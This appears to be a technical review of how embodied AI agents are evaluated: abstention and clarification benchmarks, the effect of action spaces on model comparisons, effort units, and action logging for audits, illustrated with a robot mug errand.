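The AbstainEQA benchmark combines 1,636 questions that a model should abstain from answering with 1,636 answerable ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best of the six models in the main comparison, but it abstained on only 43% of the questions where it should have, compared with 91% for people.

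| Why the agent should abstain | Example | Gemini 2.5 Pro | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several objects fit | What is on the white cabinet, when there are several? | 4% | 89% |
| The answer is a matter of taste | Is the painting beautiful? | 15% | 75% |
| The question assumes something false | What is the absent teddy bear made of? | 40% | 94% |
| It would have to touch something | What is inside the closed box? | 61% | 99% |
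| The observations don't show it | Who put the vase on the table? | 86% | 99% |

The model was worst at the case most like the mug errand, where several objects fit the description.

In *The Yes-Man Syndrome*, Yeke, Temirel and colleagues (2026) found the same weakness in plans for physical action. They paired 1,250 images from robot datasets with 6,069 requests in eight categories, including absent objects, ambiguous objects and contradictory instructions. Gemini 2.5 Flash abstained most often, on 39.0% of requests. Claude Sonnet 4.6 abstained on 26.4%, the robotics model Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 on 16.5%, and GPT-5.4 on 12.9%. Across six models, the abstention rate was 41.3% when the object was absent but only 2.6% when the request was ambiguous.

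GPT-5.4 didn't abstain on any of the 420 ambiguous requests. Its most common error across the benchmark was to pick one plausible target without asking. More reasoning didn't help GPT-5.4 Mini, which abstained on 14.2% of requests with reasoning turned off and 9.8% at the highest setting.

These rates partly reflect the prompt, which told the models to describe how they would complete the task and to be "action-oriented", but didn't mention asking or refusing. Some of the guesses may also have been reasonable, since a person who asks for "the red bowl" when there are two may be happy with either.

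### Caution is not the same as judgement

When Yeke and colleagues added an explicit policy on abstaining and some examples to the prompt, Gemini Robotics-ER's abstention rate on a sample of 1,000 requests rose from 18.2% to 93.6%, and GPT-5.4 Mini's rose from 15.4% to 88.6%. But every request in this benchmark calls for abstaining, so an agent that refused everything would score 100%.

AbstainEQA shows that such gains can be misleading. A prompt about abstaining raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's abstention rate on unanswerable questions from 29% to 76%, but its accuracy in deciding when to abstain fell from 60% to 59% because it also withheld answers it could have given. With a more detailed prompt, an agent that explored the scene abstained on 99.5% of the questions where it should have, but its accuracy was 49.7%, about what it would have achieved by always abstaining.

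*Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (Matsnev, 2026) measured how often models failed to ask when they should have and how often they asked needlessly in text-based household tasks. Half of the requests lacked either the object or its destination. The prompt told the model to rate how incomplete each request was, from 0 to 1, and to ask if the rating was at least 0.5. GPT-5.1 asked for clarification on 48% of the incomplete requests, and the request was incomplete in 94% of the runs in which it asked. DeepSeek-V3.2 missed fewer incomplete requests but asked needlessly far more often, with corresponding figures of 93% and 59%.

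Raising the threshold from 0.25 to 0.75 cut the share of incomplete requests that GPT-5.1 asked about from 62% to 4%, but the share for DeepSeek-V3.2 stayed above 90%. A designer therefore has to set the threshold separately for each model, testing it on clear requests as well as incomplete ones.

An agent can also pass a test without looking at the scene. Wu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on AbstainEQA, and its accuracy at deciding when to abstain rose to 87%. A version trained without images also reached 87%, and a simple classifier using only word frequencies reached 86%. Words such as "who" indicated which questions were unanswerable.

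The same problem can affect questions that do have answers. Garg, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Answering Without Arriving*, tested an agent that was supposed to explore several rooms before answering. It reached none of its targets in 200 episodes, yet answered 45.5% of the questions correctly, within 0.1 percentage points of the same model's score without images. A test of asking therefore needs a run without images to show how much of the score comes from the wording alone.

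### Separating questions from navigation

A robot can ask a good question and still fail to reach the object, so *Benchmarking Interaction, Beyond Policy* (Zorzi, Taioli and colleagues, 2026) tests questioning separately from navigation in a benchmark called QAsk-Nav. The agent receives a description such as "blue patchwork bed" and then sees a series of images. The last image shows the target, and the earlier ones show similar objects, which the researchers made by editing colours, features and surroundings. For each image, the agent can ask about the target or decide whether the object matches. A wrong decision ends the episode.

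The researchers used about 400 test episodes and averaged the results over three models that simulated the user. An episode counts as finished only if every decision is correct, so an agent that rejects every image finishes none.

| Agent | Correct decisions | Episodes finished | Questions per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 8% | 0.3% | 2.74 |
| AIUTA, a system of several models | 30% | 20% | 1.15 |
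| Qwen3-VL-30B | 32% | 28% | 0.12 |
| Light-CoNav, trained on examples of asking | 45% | 33% | 0.20 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93% | 89% | 0.96 |

The number of questions an agent asks is a poor measure of how useful they are. Qwen2.5-VL-7B asked the most questions and completed almost no tasks. Light-CoNav, the same model after training on Zorzi and colleagues' examples, did much better while asking far fewer questions.

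But Light-CoNav did worst when it most needed to ask. It finished 54% of episodes when the description gave the object's colour, surroundings and a distinctive feature, and 3% when the description gave only a category, such as "bed". With so little information, it tended to decide immediately. An average over all descriptions doesn't show this difference.

In full navigation tests, Light-CoNav reached the target in 10% to 14% of episodes. It is hard to judge its questions from a success rate that low, because the robot also had to explore the building and stop within 25 centimetres of the object. The separate test is also much faster, taking Light-CoNav about a second per episode, whereas a simulated navigation episode can take up to five minutes.

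### Asking early or late

Gulati and colleagues measured how useful an answer is depending on when the agent receives it. Their agents were not embodied, but used software tools, worked in a simulated office or repaired code. The researchers removed information from 84 tasks and supplied it once the agent had taken a set share of the usual number of actions, whether or not it had asked. They ran more than 6,000 trials with four models.

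The table gives the share of cases in which at least one of three attempts succeeded. A missing goal means the agent lacked information about what to produce, and a missing input means it lacked information about which data to use.

| Missing information | Known from the start | Supplied at 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% | Never supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal, software tools | 80% | 78% | 50% | 44% | 39% | 39% | 40% |
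| Input, software tools | 57% | 46% | 36% | 36% | 32% | 25% | 33% |
| Goal, code repair | 83% | 86% | 81% | 67% | 81% | 71% | 46% |
| Input, code repair | 83% | 100% | 92% | 79% | 79% | 75% | 63% |

With software tools, an answer about the goal lost most of its value if it came 30% of the way through a run instead of 10%. An answer about an input was worth less at first but lost value more slowly. In code repair, late answers still helped, which contradicts Gulati and colleagues' claim that any answer in the second half of a run is worse than none. Each row covers only 18 to 28 combinations of model and task, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance.

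When the models could choose when to ask questions, they asked late. On average, GPT-5.2 asked its first question 43% of the way through a session, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked its first at 50%.

The study explains the decline with an upper limit on the value V of an answer at time t:

V(t) ≤ V(0) × (1 − C(t)).

C(t) is the share of actions so far that depended on the missing information. The limit assumes that the agent can't undo those actions. This suggests that a robot should ask before its first action that depends on the answer, rather than after a set amount of time. If both mugs are on the counter, the robot can drive there, look at them and name them in its question before it calls `pick`. If one mug is in the kitchen and the other in the study, the first drive already depends on the answer, so the robot should ask before it leaves.

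### Questions that people find easy to answer

KnowNo decides when the robot should ask, but not how to word the question. Terashima, Yano and Tamukoh (2026), in *Adaptive Question Generation for Ambiguous Robot Instructions*, choose the feature that should narrow down the candidates most. If C is the set of candidates and a is a feature, such as colour, the information gain is

IG(a) = H(C) − H(C | a),

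the uncertainty before the answer minus the average uncertainty after it.

Suppose the user is equally likely to want any of four mugs, two white, one blue and one red, so the uncertainty is 2 bits. If the robot asks about colour, there is a 50% chance that the answer is white, which leaves two mugs, and a 50% chance that it is blue or red, which leaves one. On average 0.5 bits remain, a gain of 1.5 bits. If two mugs are large and two are small, asking about size always leaves two mugs and gains only 1 bit, so the robot should ask about colour.

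When two features have the same gain, the system picks the one people remember better. In a survey, 1,200 people looked at a picture of an object, closed it and ranked the object's features by how memorable and useful they were. For cups, colour ranked first and size last. For books and drinks, printed text ranked first.

The researchers then had people answer questions about photographs of real objects, and a model used each answer to identify the target. The model succeeded 88.5% of the time with the researchers' questions, 79.4% when it wrote its own questions freely, and 73.7% when it had to pick one feature itself. People also ranked the researchers' questions as the easiest to answer.

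The trial used one question per scene and only scenes where asking about the right feature could resolve the ambiguity. It did not involve a robot, and the researchers excluded objects that the model had failed to detect. Terashima and colleagues also note that their participants were mostly in Japan, so the ranking of features may differ elsewhere.

Yes/no questions and requests to confirm usually give the robot less information than open questions. If four equally likely mugs all have different colours, the answer to "Which colour?" provides 2 bits, while the answer to "Is it the red one?" provides about 0.8 on average. However, the yes/no questions in Ask-to-Act make answers easy to check.

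### Simulated users and real people

Most of these experiments use software instead of a person to answer the agent's questions. In Ask-to-Act, a language model that knows the target is always available to answer. Matsnev's simulated user reveals the complete request whenever the agent asks for clarification, so a vague question works as well as a precise one. Gulati and colleagues' simulated user also supplies exactly the missing information. Problems that would appear with a real person can go unnoticed when answers are scripted. In Pathak and Krishna's study, for example, natural wording made some answers much less useful.

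Each simplification makes asking look more valuable. Suppose the robot has two candidate mugs and no idea which is right. Guessing succeeds 50% of the time, and a perfect user raises this to 100%. Now suppose the user replies 80% of the time, and the robot gets the right mug from 88.5% of replies, the rate in Terashima and colleagues' trial. If it guesses when no reply comes, it succeeds in

0.8 × 0.885 + 0.2 × 0.5 ≈ 81%

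of cases. The gain from asking falls from 50 percentage points to 31, before counting the interruption. The 80% is invented, but a test with a script that always replies can't show what the real figure is.

A simulated user can still be good enough to compare agents. Zorzi and colleagues replaced their simulated user's answers with human ones and report similar performance. However, their simulated user could see a picture of the target, while a person asking for a mug from another room has to remember what it looks like and may not know that there are two like it.

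Trials with people have shown that wording affects whether the robot finds the right object. In a study with twelve participants, Seo and colleagues found that constant messages annoy the people who receive them. These trials haven't shown how often people at home will answer a robot, how accurate their answers will be when they are busy, or how many questions they will accept before they stop using the robot.

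### A test plan for the mug errand

One request, "Bring me the blue mug", is enough to test asking if the scene changes. An agent that uses only the words can't tell these cases apart:

| Request is | Scene | Right response |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | One blue mug and one white mug on the counter | Bring the blue mug without asking |
| Clear | Two identical blue mugs | Bring either |
| Clear after a look | The only blue mug is in a cupboard the robot can open | Open the cupboard, then bring the mug |
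| Ambiguous | A plain blue mug and a striped one on the counter | Ask before `pick` |
| Ambiguous | The plain mug is in the kitchen and the striped one in the study, and the robot has seen both | Ask before driving to either |
| Unanswerable | There is no blue mug in the house | Search, then say so |
| Unanswerable | The only blue mug is behind a locked door | Say that it can't reach the mug |

A request is unanswerable here if the robot can't carry it out as stated, whatever the user replies. For example, if the robot can't bring the mug the user asked for, offering a white one instead is a good response, but bringing the white one without saying anything is not.

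Evaluators should run each scene at least 50 times, varying the mugs' positions, the lighting and the route. With 50 runs, a rate near 50% still has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points either way. They should report separately how often the agent asks in time when the request is ambiguous, how often it asks needlessly when the request is clear, and how often it correctly reports that it can't do the errand. They should also record whether the user gets the right mug.

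Evaluators can then repeat the runs separately with blank camera images, with `ask_user` removed, and with fixed rules that always or never ask. If blank images barely change the results, the agent isn't using what it sees. If removing `ask_user` doesn't reduce success in the ambiguous scenes, its questions aren't helping.

Running each ambiguous scene twice, with the user choosing the plain mug once and the striped mug once, tests whether the agent uses the answers. An agent that ignores them gets both runs right in only a quarter of pairs if it picks at random, and in none if it always picks the plain mug.

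Testing should start with a scripted user who answers correctly, so that any mistakes come from the robot. Later tests can add replies in everyday language, wrong answers, replies such as "the usual one", long delays and silence. In some runs, the tester can move the chosen mug while the robot waits, to see whether the robot checks again before it picks it up.

The final test should involve people who have something else to do in the next room. Each person chooses a mug privately before the run and gets no coaching on how to answer. The experimenters measure how long people take to reply, whether they get the mug they chose, and whether they would rather the robot had asked less or more. The participants' reply rate and accuracy should replace the values in the script before anyone uses it to set the robot's threshold for asking.

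## Comparing agents that have different action spaces

A success rate on the mug errand depends on both the model and its list of actions. Suppose one laboratory reports that its robot brought the right mug in 80% of runs, and another reports 60%. If the first robot had a `pick` skill and the second had only gripper commands, these figures don't show which model is better, because the second model might have scored 90% with the skill.

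In *RUIBench*, Bai, Zeng and colleagues (2026) measured how much the available commands affect success. They gave two coding agents, Claude Code running Claude Opus 5.5 and Codex running GPT-6 Astra, the same cameras, perception tools, robot controller and 30 simulated tasks, and changed only the commands for moving the robot. Across 13 sets of commands, Claude Code's success rate ranged from 45% to 81%. The table gives the six sets with which the agent issued one action per arm in each reply.

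| Commands | Claude Code: success | Cost per run | Codex: success | Cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint angles | 66.0% | $1.48 | 70.0% | $2.15 |
| Relative movements of any size | 62.7% | $1.34 | 66.0% | $1.71 |
| Steps of a fixed size | 45.3% | $2.01 | 72.0% | $2.37 |
| Gripper positions | 75.3% | $1.19 | 74.7% | $1.58 |
| Points in the image | 61.3% | $1.49 | 64.0% | $1.42 |
| Skills | 73.3% | $0.90 | 74.0% | $1.09 |

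With fixed-size steps, Codex led Claude Code by 27 points. With gripper positions or skills, the two were level. The leading agent also changed with the action space in four of the five groups of tasks. On tasks that need careful contact, such as inserting a graphics card, Claude Code succeeded 70% of the time with skills and Codex 47%, but with fixed-size steps Claude Code succeeded 47% of the time and Codex 67%. These percentages are consistent with about 30 runs each, so some of the reversals may be due to chance.

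If S(m, A) is the success rate of model m with action list A, the gap between two models with different lists has two parts:

S(m₁, A₁) − S(m₂, A₂) = [S(m₁, A₁) − S(m₂, A₁)] + [S(m₂, A₁) − S(m₂, A₂)].

The first bracket compares the agents on one action list, and the second compares the lists for one agent. Claude Code with gripper positions beat Codex with image points by 75.3 − 64.0 = 11.3 points. If we compare the agents on gripper positions, 0.6 points came from the agent and 10.7 from the list. If we compare them on image points, the split is −2.7 and 14.0, so Codex is the slightly better agent. Calculating either split requires more than the two original scores.

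The wording of the action list matters too. In an experiment in *Show-Harness* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro moved a robot arm with six actions, and the researchers varied the actions' names and descriptions. Meaningless symbols worked nearly as well as ordinary names if the prompt explained what each one did. Without explanations, the model had to work out what the symbols did by trying them, and it succeeded in 1 of 20 episodes. Names can matter more to an agent that has trained on them. *What Do Agents Learn from Trajectory-SFT* tests this in a text-based household game by renaming `take` to `grab` and then to `z2` without changing the task.

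### What EmbodiedBench showed in 2025

Yang and colleagues tested 19 models on two sets of household chores with skills, and on navigation and arm control with small movements.

| Agent | Chores in ALFRED | Chores in Habitat | Navigation | Arm control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.0% | 68.0% | 44.7% | 25.4% |
| GPT-4o | 56.3% | 59.0% | 57.7% | 28.9% |
| GPT-4o without images | 58.0% | 56.0% | 17.4% | 16.2% |

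Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the best model with skills, and GPT-4o was the best with small movements. Yang and colleagues concluded that models did well at high-level tasks and struggled with low-level ones, especially arm control. But the tasks changed along with the actions, so we can't tell from the scores how much of the difficulty came from the actions. GPT-4o was about as successful at navigating with small movements as at doing chores with skills, and did much worse only at arm control.

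Removing the images barely affected GPT-4o's results on the chores. The skills named their objects, as in "find an apple", and the simulator reported in text whether each call had worked. A good score was therefore weak evidence that a model could understand its camera images.

The arm results are now out of date. In November 2026, Wu and colleagues reported a success rate of 83% for GPT-6 Astra under direct control on a different set of simulated arm tasks. Because the tasks differ, the two figures don't measure the exact improvement, but the best models no longer fail at most such tasks.

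### The case for high-level actions: ESI-Bench

*ESI-Bench* (Hong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses high-level actions to test spatial reasoning. The benchmark has 3,081 questions about simulated rooms, such as whether a chestnut is inside a glass or only behind it. The agent can move, turn, pick things up, put them in or on other things, fill containers and pour from them. It has 30 steps to explore and answer.

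With low-level control, a wrong answer might come from a slipping grasp or a drifting base. Hong and colleagues leave these problems out so that they can attribute failures to the agent's reasoning. They also separate two kinds of reasoning failure by showing the model the views that a correct sequence of actions would produce. If the model then answers correctly, its mistake was in choosing where to look or what to handle.

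| Question | GPT-5, exploring | GPT-5, given the right views | People, exploring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which container does each object fit in? | 42.5% | 95.0% | 92.5% |
| Are two objects touching? | 64.2% | 90.0% | 88.3% |
| What kind of triangle do three objects form? | 26.0% | 26.0% | 74.3% |

The people used the same actions as the models and scored 92.5% on the container questions, so the actions were sufficient. GPT-5 scored 95.0% when given the right images, so it could interpret them. Its low score when exploring came mainly from choosing actions poorly. For the triangles, better views didn't help.

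Hong and colleagues accept that low-level control matters but treat it as a separate question. The results of Bai and colleagues suggest that the two questions are not fully separate, since the ranking of two agents can reverse when the set of commands changes. A high score on ESI-Bench shows that a model can choose suitable actions from the benchmark's set, but not that a robot could carry them out.

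### The case for low-level actions: NativeEmbodied

Peng, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *How Foundational Skills Influence VLM-based Embodied Agents*, object to ready-made commands such as "look at the apple" because an agent that uses them never has to aim its own camera. Their benchmark, NativeEmbodied, has 1,085 test cases in simulated homes. The agent can move in four directions and turn or tilt its view in four directions, choosing every distance and angle itself.

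A failure with such small actions could have many causes, so Peng and colleagues combine three complex tasks with four tests of single abilities. To test aiming, for example, they place the agent near a visible object and let it change only its view. To test planning, they provide ready-made navigation. They evaluate 15 models, three of which appear here.

| Test | o3 | Claude 4 Opus | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
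| **Complex tasks** | | | |
| Explore and answer a question | 52% | 38% | 37% |
| Find an object and centre it in view | 35% | 5% | 1% |
| Put an object in its place | 38% | 36% | 22% |
| **Single abilities** | | | |
| Describe the objects in view (F1 score) | 84 | 80 | 74 |
| Centre a nearby object | 64% | 39% | 8% |
| Move to a visible object | 63% | 53% | 50% |
| Plan with ready-made navigation | 73% | 68% | 59% |

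GPT-4o almost never managed to find and centre an object, and the single tests suggest that centring was the main difficulty. It could describe scenes and make plans, but it centred even a nearby object in only 8% of cases.

Peng and colleagues then gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet help with one ability at a time. A `LookAt` command, which aimed the camera, made the largest difference when the agent had to find and centre an object. Help with planning and navigation improved performance on the other two complex tasks, while a text description of the visible objects made little difference on any task. An evaluator can therefore measure the effect of a missing ability by running the test with and without a ready-made command that supplies it.

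All 15 models date from 2025 or earlier, so the method is more useful now than the scores. The benchmark is not entirely low-level, because Peng and colleagues add the commands `PickUp`, `PutIn`, `Open` and `Close` for putting objects away. The scores therefore don't measure grasping.

The worry that ready-made commands hide missing abilities fits the results in *Embodied Skill Bench*. One model scored 11% under direct control and 63% with skills only, while another scored 92% and 61%. A buyer whose robot will only ever use those skills could reasonably treat the two models as equals and choose the cheaper one. But a safety evaluator who saw only the scores with skills would miss that the second model can control an arm very well without them.

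### Scoring only the physical outcome

Another option is to let every system use its own controls. *WorldLeague* (Zhou, Li and Wang, 2026) compared 13 systems this way on 60 simulated tasks, scoring only what happened to the objects and the robot. Eight were general models that chose motions through a common harness. The other five were trained robot policies with their own controls and, in some cases, different robots. Claude Fable 5.2 did best, achieving 13 of the 60 goals.

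This suits someone choosing a complete robot system, but it can't show whether a system won because of its model, its controls or its body. The study also shows why testing only a model's answers is not enough. In 347 episodes, a model correctly answered every question about the scene and what had happened in it, but in 72% of those episodes it had made no measurable progress toward the physical goal. Zhou and colleagues adapted 47 of their tasks from ESI-Bench scenes but used different questions, some of which were only about how the scene looked at the start.

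### Units of effort

Two agents with the same success rate may need very different amounts of work. In tests by Bai and colleagues, Codex did about equally well with fixed-size steps and with skills, but using skills cost less than half as much. No single unit measures this work for every action space.

| Unit | What it is good for | When it misleads |
|---|---|---|
| Actions | Comparing agents with the same list | One agent's actions do more than the other's |
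| Model calls | Estimating delays from a slow model | One call returns a whole program |
| Simulator steps | Measuring movement | The simulator pauses while the model thinks |
| Tokens | Estimating price | Models charge different prices, or repeated input costs less |
| Seconds | Measuring how long a user waits | A busy server slows one model down |

In *Embodied Skill Bench*, for example, delegating small movements to Jev raised GPT-6 Astra's action count but more than halved the time it took. Of these units, seconds are the closest to what a user notices. Bai and colleagues count every model reply as 8 seconds of simulated time, during which objects keep moving, so that server speed doesn't affect the results. They based this figure on 4,067 measured replies, about three-quarters of which were faster. The drawback is that a model's time doesn't improve when the model itself is faster.

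Giving agents the same number of actions is a poor way to compare action lists. Thirty skill calls are more than enough for the mug errand, but thirty gripper commands might not get the mug off the counter. Hong and colleagues varied their 30-step limit and found that Gemini 3.1 gained almost nothing from more steps. That result applies to their action list, so an evaluator who changes the actions has to repeat the check.

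How failures are counted can also change which agent does better. When Peng and colleagues asked models to find and centre an object, Claude 4 Opus averaged 6.9 steps in its successful attempts and o3 averaged 15.6, but o3 succeeded over seven times as often. Peng and colleagues therefore also report an average that counts each failure as 31 steps, one more than the limit. On that measure o3 did better, averaging 25.7 steps to Claude 4 Opus's 29.8.

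### Charging for messages and actions by time

Counting turns is especially misleading when agents talk, because a short message then costs as much as carrying a mug across the room. In October 2026, Cai, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Discovery-Probability Graph Planning for Embodied Agents in Tasks with Hidden Cooperation Requirements*, proposed charging messages by length and actions by duration. Each step t takes

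Tₜ = max(Pₜ, Sₜ, Iₜ).

Pₜ is the time the agents' physical actions take, Sₜ is the length of the longest message divided by a transmission rate, and Iₜ is the minimum time counted for a step in which no agent does anything. The sum over all steps is the embodied execution time.

In one of their two simulators, Cai and colleagues time messages at 2,500 characters per second. A grasp takes 1.6 seconds, opening something takes 3.2, and driving takes 1 second per unit of distance. They set these values using timings from thousands of simulated actions. If one robot sends a 500-character message while the other opens a cupboard, the step takes 3.2 seconds, because the message takes only 0.2. If the other robot is idle, the step takes 0.2 seconds. The sender can't start a physical action in the same step, so sending a message can still delay its own work.

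Message length matters because some systems write far more than others. CoTS, whose agents review each other's plans, sent 42 messages per run, while CoELA, an earlier system of talking agents, sent 23.5. The messages added 33.4 seconds to a run with CoTS but only 0.3 seconds to a run with CoELA.

Whether CoELA or PCE is more efficient depends on the unit used to measure efficiency. PCE is a planner by Seo and colleagues that rarely sends messages. Both used GPT-4o mini on the same 100 household tasks, three times each, with a limit of 600 seconds.

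| Average per run | CoELA | PCE |
|---|---|---|
| Physical time | 129.8 s | 138.7 s |
| Time added by messages | 0.3 s | 0.001 s |
| Messages | 23.5 | 1.9 |
| Model calls | 128.0 | 72.5 |
| Tokens | 143,560 | 123,120 |

By embodied execution time, CoELA wins with about 130.1 seconds to 138.7. By messages, model calls or tokens, PCE wins. PCE also wins if every message costs a full second, the benchmark's charge for turning around:

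CoELA: 129.8 + 23.5 × 1 = 153.3 seconds

PCE: 138.7 + 1.9 × 1 = 140.6 seconds.

The two are equal when a message takes about 0.41 seconds. This calculation assumes that messages never overlap with movement, so it somewhat overstates the time they add.

CoELA's lead also depends on PCE's failed runs. CoELA finished all 300 runs, while PCE failed 13, and a failed run can use up the whole 600 seconds. On the 264 runs that all five systems in the study completed, PCE was faster, taking 113.1 seconds to CoELA's 124.0.

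Embodied execution time leaves out the time spent on model calls, which could be longer than the time it counts. If each call took 8 seconds and the two agents always made their calls in parallel, the calls would add about 512 seconds to a CoELA run and 290 to a PCE run. The measure is useful for comparing how well agents organise their physical work, but not for estimating how long a user would wait for a task to be finished.

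### A procedure for reporting results

1. Publish the whole action list, including the descriptions the model reads, the size of each movement and the rule for invalid calls. Give the model's version and reasoning setting, and name the harness.

2. Give every model the same observations and prompts. When Yang and colleagues removed the boxes that marked objects in the image, GPT-4o's success at basic arm tasks fell from 40% to 27%. Removing text feedback cost it 10 points on basic chores, more than the 8 points that separated it from Claude 3.5 Sonnet there. If the prompt contains worked examples, use the same tasks for each list and rewrite only the actions. State whether the agent learns that it has succeeded or must judge this itself.

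3. Run each model under at least two lists, such as gripper positions and skills, on the same tasks. Report every combination separately, since an average over lists hides reversals. Showing that a list changes the gap between two models takes many runs. With 50 independent runs per combination and rates near 50%, the change in the gap has a margin of error of about 28 percentage points.

4. State which skills are oracle skills, and whether object positions come from cameras or from the simulator. Chang and colleagues' agents lost 16 points when learned skills replaced oracle ones, so a table that mixes the two is not a ranking of models.

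5. Have people do the tasks with the same actions, images and limits. They should get the same number of attempts too, unlike the programmers in CaP-X, who could debug their programs for days or weeks.

6. Report model calls, tokens and seconds, with thinking time and physical time listed separately. Say how failed runs enter the averages. Success rates at several time limits, which Cai and colleagues provide, show whether a slow agent fails or only needs longer.

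7. If the result is meant to apply to a real robot, repeat at least part of the comparison on one. Bai and colleagues found that the commands that worked best in simulation were not always the best on a real arm.

Suppose an evaluator follows this procedure for the mug errand and gets these invented results:

| Who chooses the actions | Gripper positions | Skills |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 20% | 60% |
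| Model B | 80% | 62% |
| A person | 90% | 64% |

With skills alone, the two models look equally mediocre. The person's 64% suggests that the skills are limiting performance, so replacing the model would help little. The gripper column shows that B is much better at controlling the arm. The designer should improve the skills or give B the gripper commands as well, then rerun the test.

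## Recording actions so that behaviour can be audited

A success rate measures how often the household robot brings the right mug, but doesn't explain why the robot broke one. To explain a single event, an auditor has to work out from the harness's records what happened, what the agent had seen by then, what instructions and messages it had received, what else it could have done, and who approved the action.

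### What each kind of action leaves behind

A skill call such as `pick(mug_2)` is easy to read because it names the action and the object, but it doesn't show how hard the gripper squeezed or which software moved the arm. In Thea, the harness built by Wang and colleagues, `pick_up` can run a generated program or either of two trained policies, and engineers can upgrade any of them without changing the call. Two identical lines in a log can therefore stand for quite different movements, so the harness should record the name and version of the software behind each call.

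Under direct control, the log contains every movement the model chose, but it is hard to read because it lists dozens of gripper positions without naming the object involved, such as a mug. The harness can prompt the model to state a purpose for each group of commands, as Du and colleagues did. This makes the log readable, but the auditor still has to check each stated purpose against the movements.

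A reviewer can inspect a program before it runs and may notice, for example, that one branch throws an object away. But the program doesn't show which branch the robot followed, since that depended on what the camera detected. The harness should save the program and log each call the program makes, with the arguments and results.

A trained policy outputs movements without reasons for them. If the harness has saved the images, the policy's version and any random seed, an auditor can rerun the policy and check whether it produces the same movement. This can confirm how the policy behaves in that situation, but it doesn't explain why the policy behaves that way.

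### Reading Thea's published logs

Wang and colleagues published logs of four errands. In one, a user asks for a bottle of water on the table. The robot drives to the pantry, asks which drink to bring instead, and delivers orange juice. Each log entry records the model's reasoning and its call, and the evaluator's verdict follows each pick or placement. A reader can follow the whole errand in a few minutes.

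The robot asked the user, "No plain water; which drink should I bring?" In its reasoning, it noted only that the camera showed no bottle that was clearly plain water. There may have been a bottle of plain water that the model couldn't identify, but the user never learned this. An auditor would need the camera image from that turn to tell whether the message was true.

Messages and questions are useful evidence of what the model claimed or was unsure about. But the PARTNR agents often named objects they had never seen, so the auditor has to check each message against what the sender's cameras had detected by the time it was sent.

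The log also records `desk_24` as the destination, but not why the model took this desk to be the table the user meant. If the drink had gone to the wrong place, an auditor could not tell from the log whether the model had good grounds for its choice.

To keep the logs short, Wang and colleagues grouped consecutive small base movements and summarised the reasoning once per group. In the log of a humanoid robot delivering snacks, they also left out controller checks, camera refreshes and the steps inside each drive. These cuts make sense in a publication, but an auditor would need the missing steps if a mug fell during a drive. The harness should keep the full log and produce the short version from it.

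Another errand began without a request, when a monitor reported that an unoccupied desk had objects on it. The model loaded written rules for tidying, classified an empty juice bottle as rubbish, notified the user and threw the bottle away without waiting for a reply. Nobody approved this action, so its authority came from the rules. Because those rules are in an editable text file, an auditor needs the version that applied at the time.

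The harness also has to save the model's input separately for every decision, because the conversation left at the end of an errand does not match what the model read at each turn. Before each decision, Thea replaces the camera images and the scene summary with new ones. It may also shorten the history of a long session, and it adds lessons from earlier errands to its tool descriptions.

### A record for one action

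The following record covers one action in an invented errand. The robot has picked up a blue mug and is about to drive to the user.

```
action         run 318, action 3
times          chosen 14:02:44.0, started 14:02:44.6,
               ended 14:02:58.5
model          name, version and reasoning setting
input          saved copy of everything the model read
request        "Bring me the blue mug."
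last sighting  mug_2, wrist camera, 14:02:41
available      navigate, pick, place, hand_over,
               ask_user, notify_user
call           navigate(user)
stated reason  "I have the mug. The user is next door."
approval       not required, rule set 12
limits         maximum speed 0.8 m/s, call unchanged
run by         navigation software 4.1
result         failed: mug_2 no longer in gripper
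verdict        failed, evaluator version 7, image 8812
trace          sensor and movement file 318-3
```

The `available` field lists the actions the model could have taken but doesn't show which ones it considered. If the harness has the model score several options before acting, as KnowNo does, it should save the options and their scores too. Asking the model afterwards which alternatives it considered is less reliable, because the answer is new text and may not match the original decision.

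When an action needs approval, the record should identify who gave it, the exact action and object they approved, and what the robot showed them. If the harness changes or blocks a call, the record should contain the original call, what the robot did, and the rule that caused the change or block.

### The mug is broken

Suppose the user finds the blue mug in pieces on the floor. The log of skill calls contains four lines:

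```
14:02:12  navigate(counter)   succeeded
14:02:31  pick(mug_2)         succeeded
14:02:44  navigate(user)      failed: mug_2 not in gripper
14:03:10  notify_user("I dropped the mug.")
```

These lines show that the model chose `mug_2`, that the evaluator accepted the pick, and that the mug left the gripper during the drive without the model calling an action to release it. They don't show why. The grip may have been too weak, the gripper may have opened because of a fault, or someone may have knocked the mug out of it. The final message doesn't help identify the cause, since the model may have inferred from the failed drive that it dropped the mug.

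The sensor and movement trace narrows this down:

| Time | Speed | Gripper command | Force per finger | Gripper opening | Nearest obstacle ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14:02:58.0 | 0.8 m/s | Hold | 5 N | 80 mm | More than 1 m |
| 14:02:58.1 | 0.8 m/s | Hold | 5 N | 80 mm | 0.3 m |
| 14:02:58.2 | 0 m/s | Hold | 5 N | 80 mm | 0.3 m |
| 14:02:58.5 | 0 m/s | Hold | 0 N | 62 mm | 0.3 m |

The robot stopped within a tenth of a second after something appeared in front of it. The mug was gone from the gripper 0.3 seconds later, although the gripper never received a command to open. The fingers closed further because nothing was between them.

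An auditor can check whether the stop was enough to cause the slip. Two fingers that each press with force F can resist sliding up to 2μF, where μ is the coefficient of friction. With μ = 0.4 and F = 5 N, that is 4.0 N. If the fingers press from the left and right, a mug of mass m needs

m√(g² + a²)

to stay in place, where g is the acceleration due to gravity and a is how quickly the robot slows down. For a mug of 0.35 kg, this is 3.4 N at a steady speed. Stopping from 0.8 m/s in a tenth of a second makes a equal to 8 m/s² and raises the figure to 4.4 N. So the grip was strong enough to carry the mug but not to hold it through an emergency stop. The auditor would have to measure the friction on a similar mug, and a different value could change the conclusion.

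| Question | Skill calls and results only | With the sensor and movement trace |
|---|---|---|
| When did the mug leave the gripper? | At some point in a 14-second drive | Within 0.3 seconds of the stop |
| Did the gripper receive a command to open? | Not from the model | No |
| Was the grip too weak? | Unknown | Yes, for a sudden stop |
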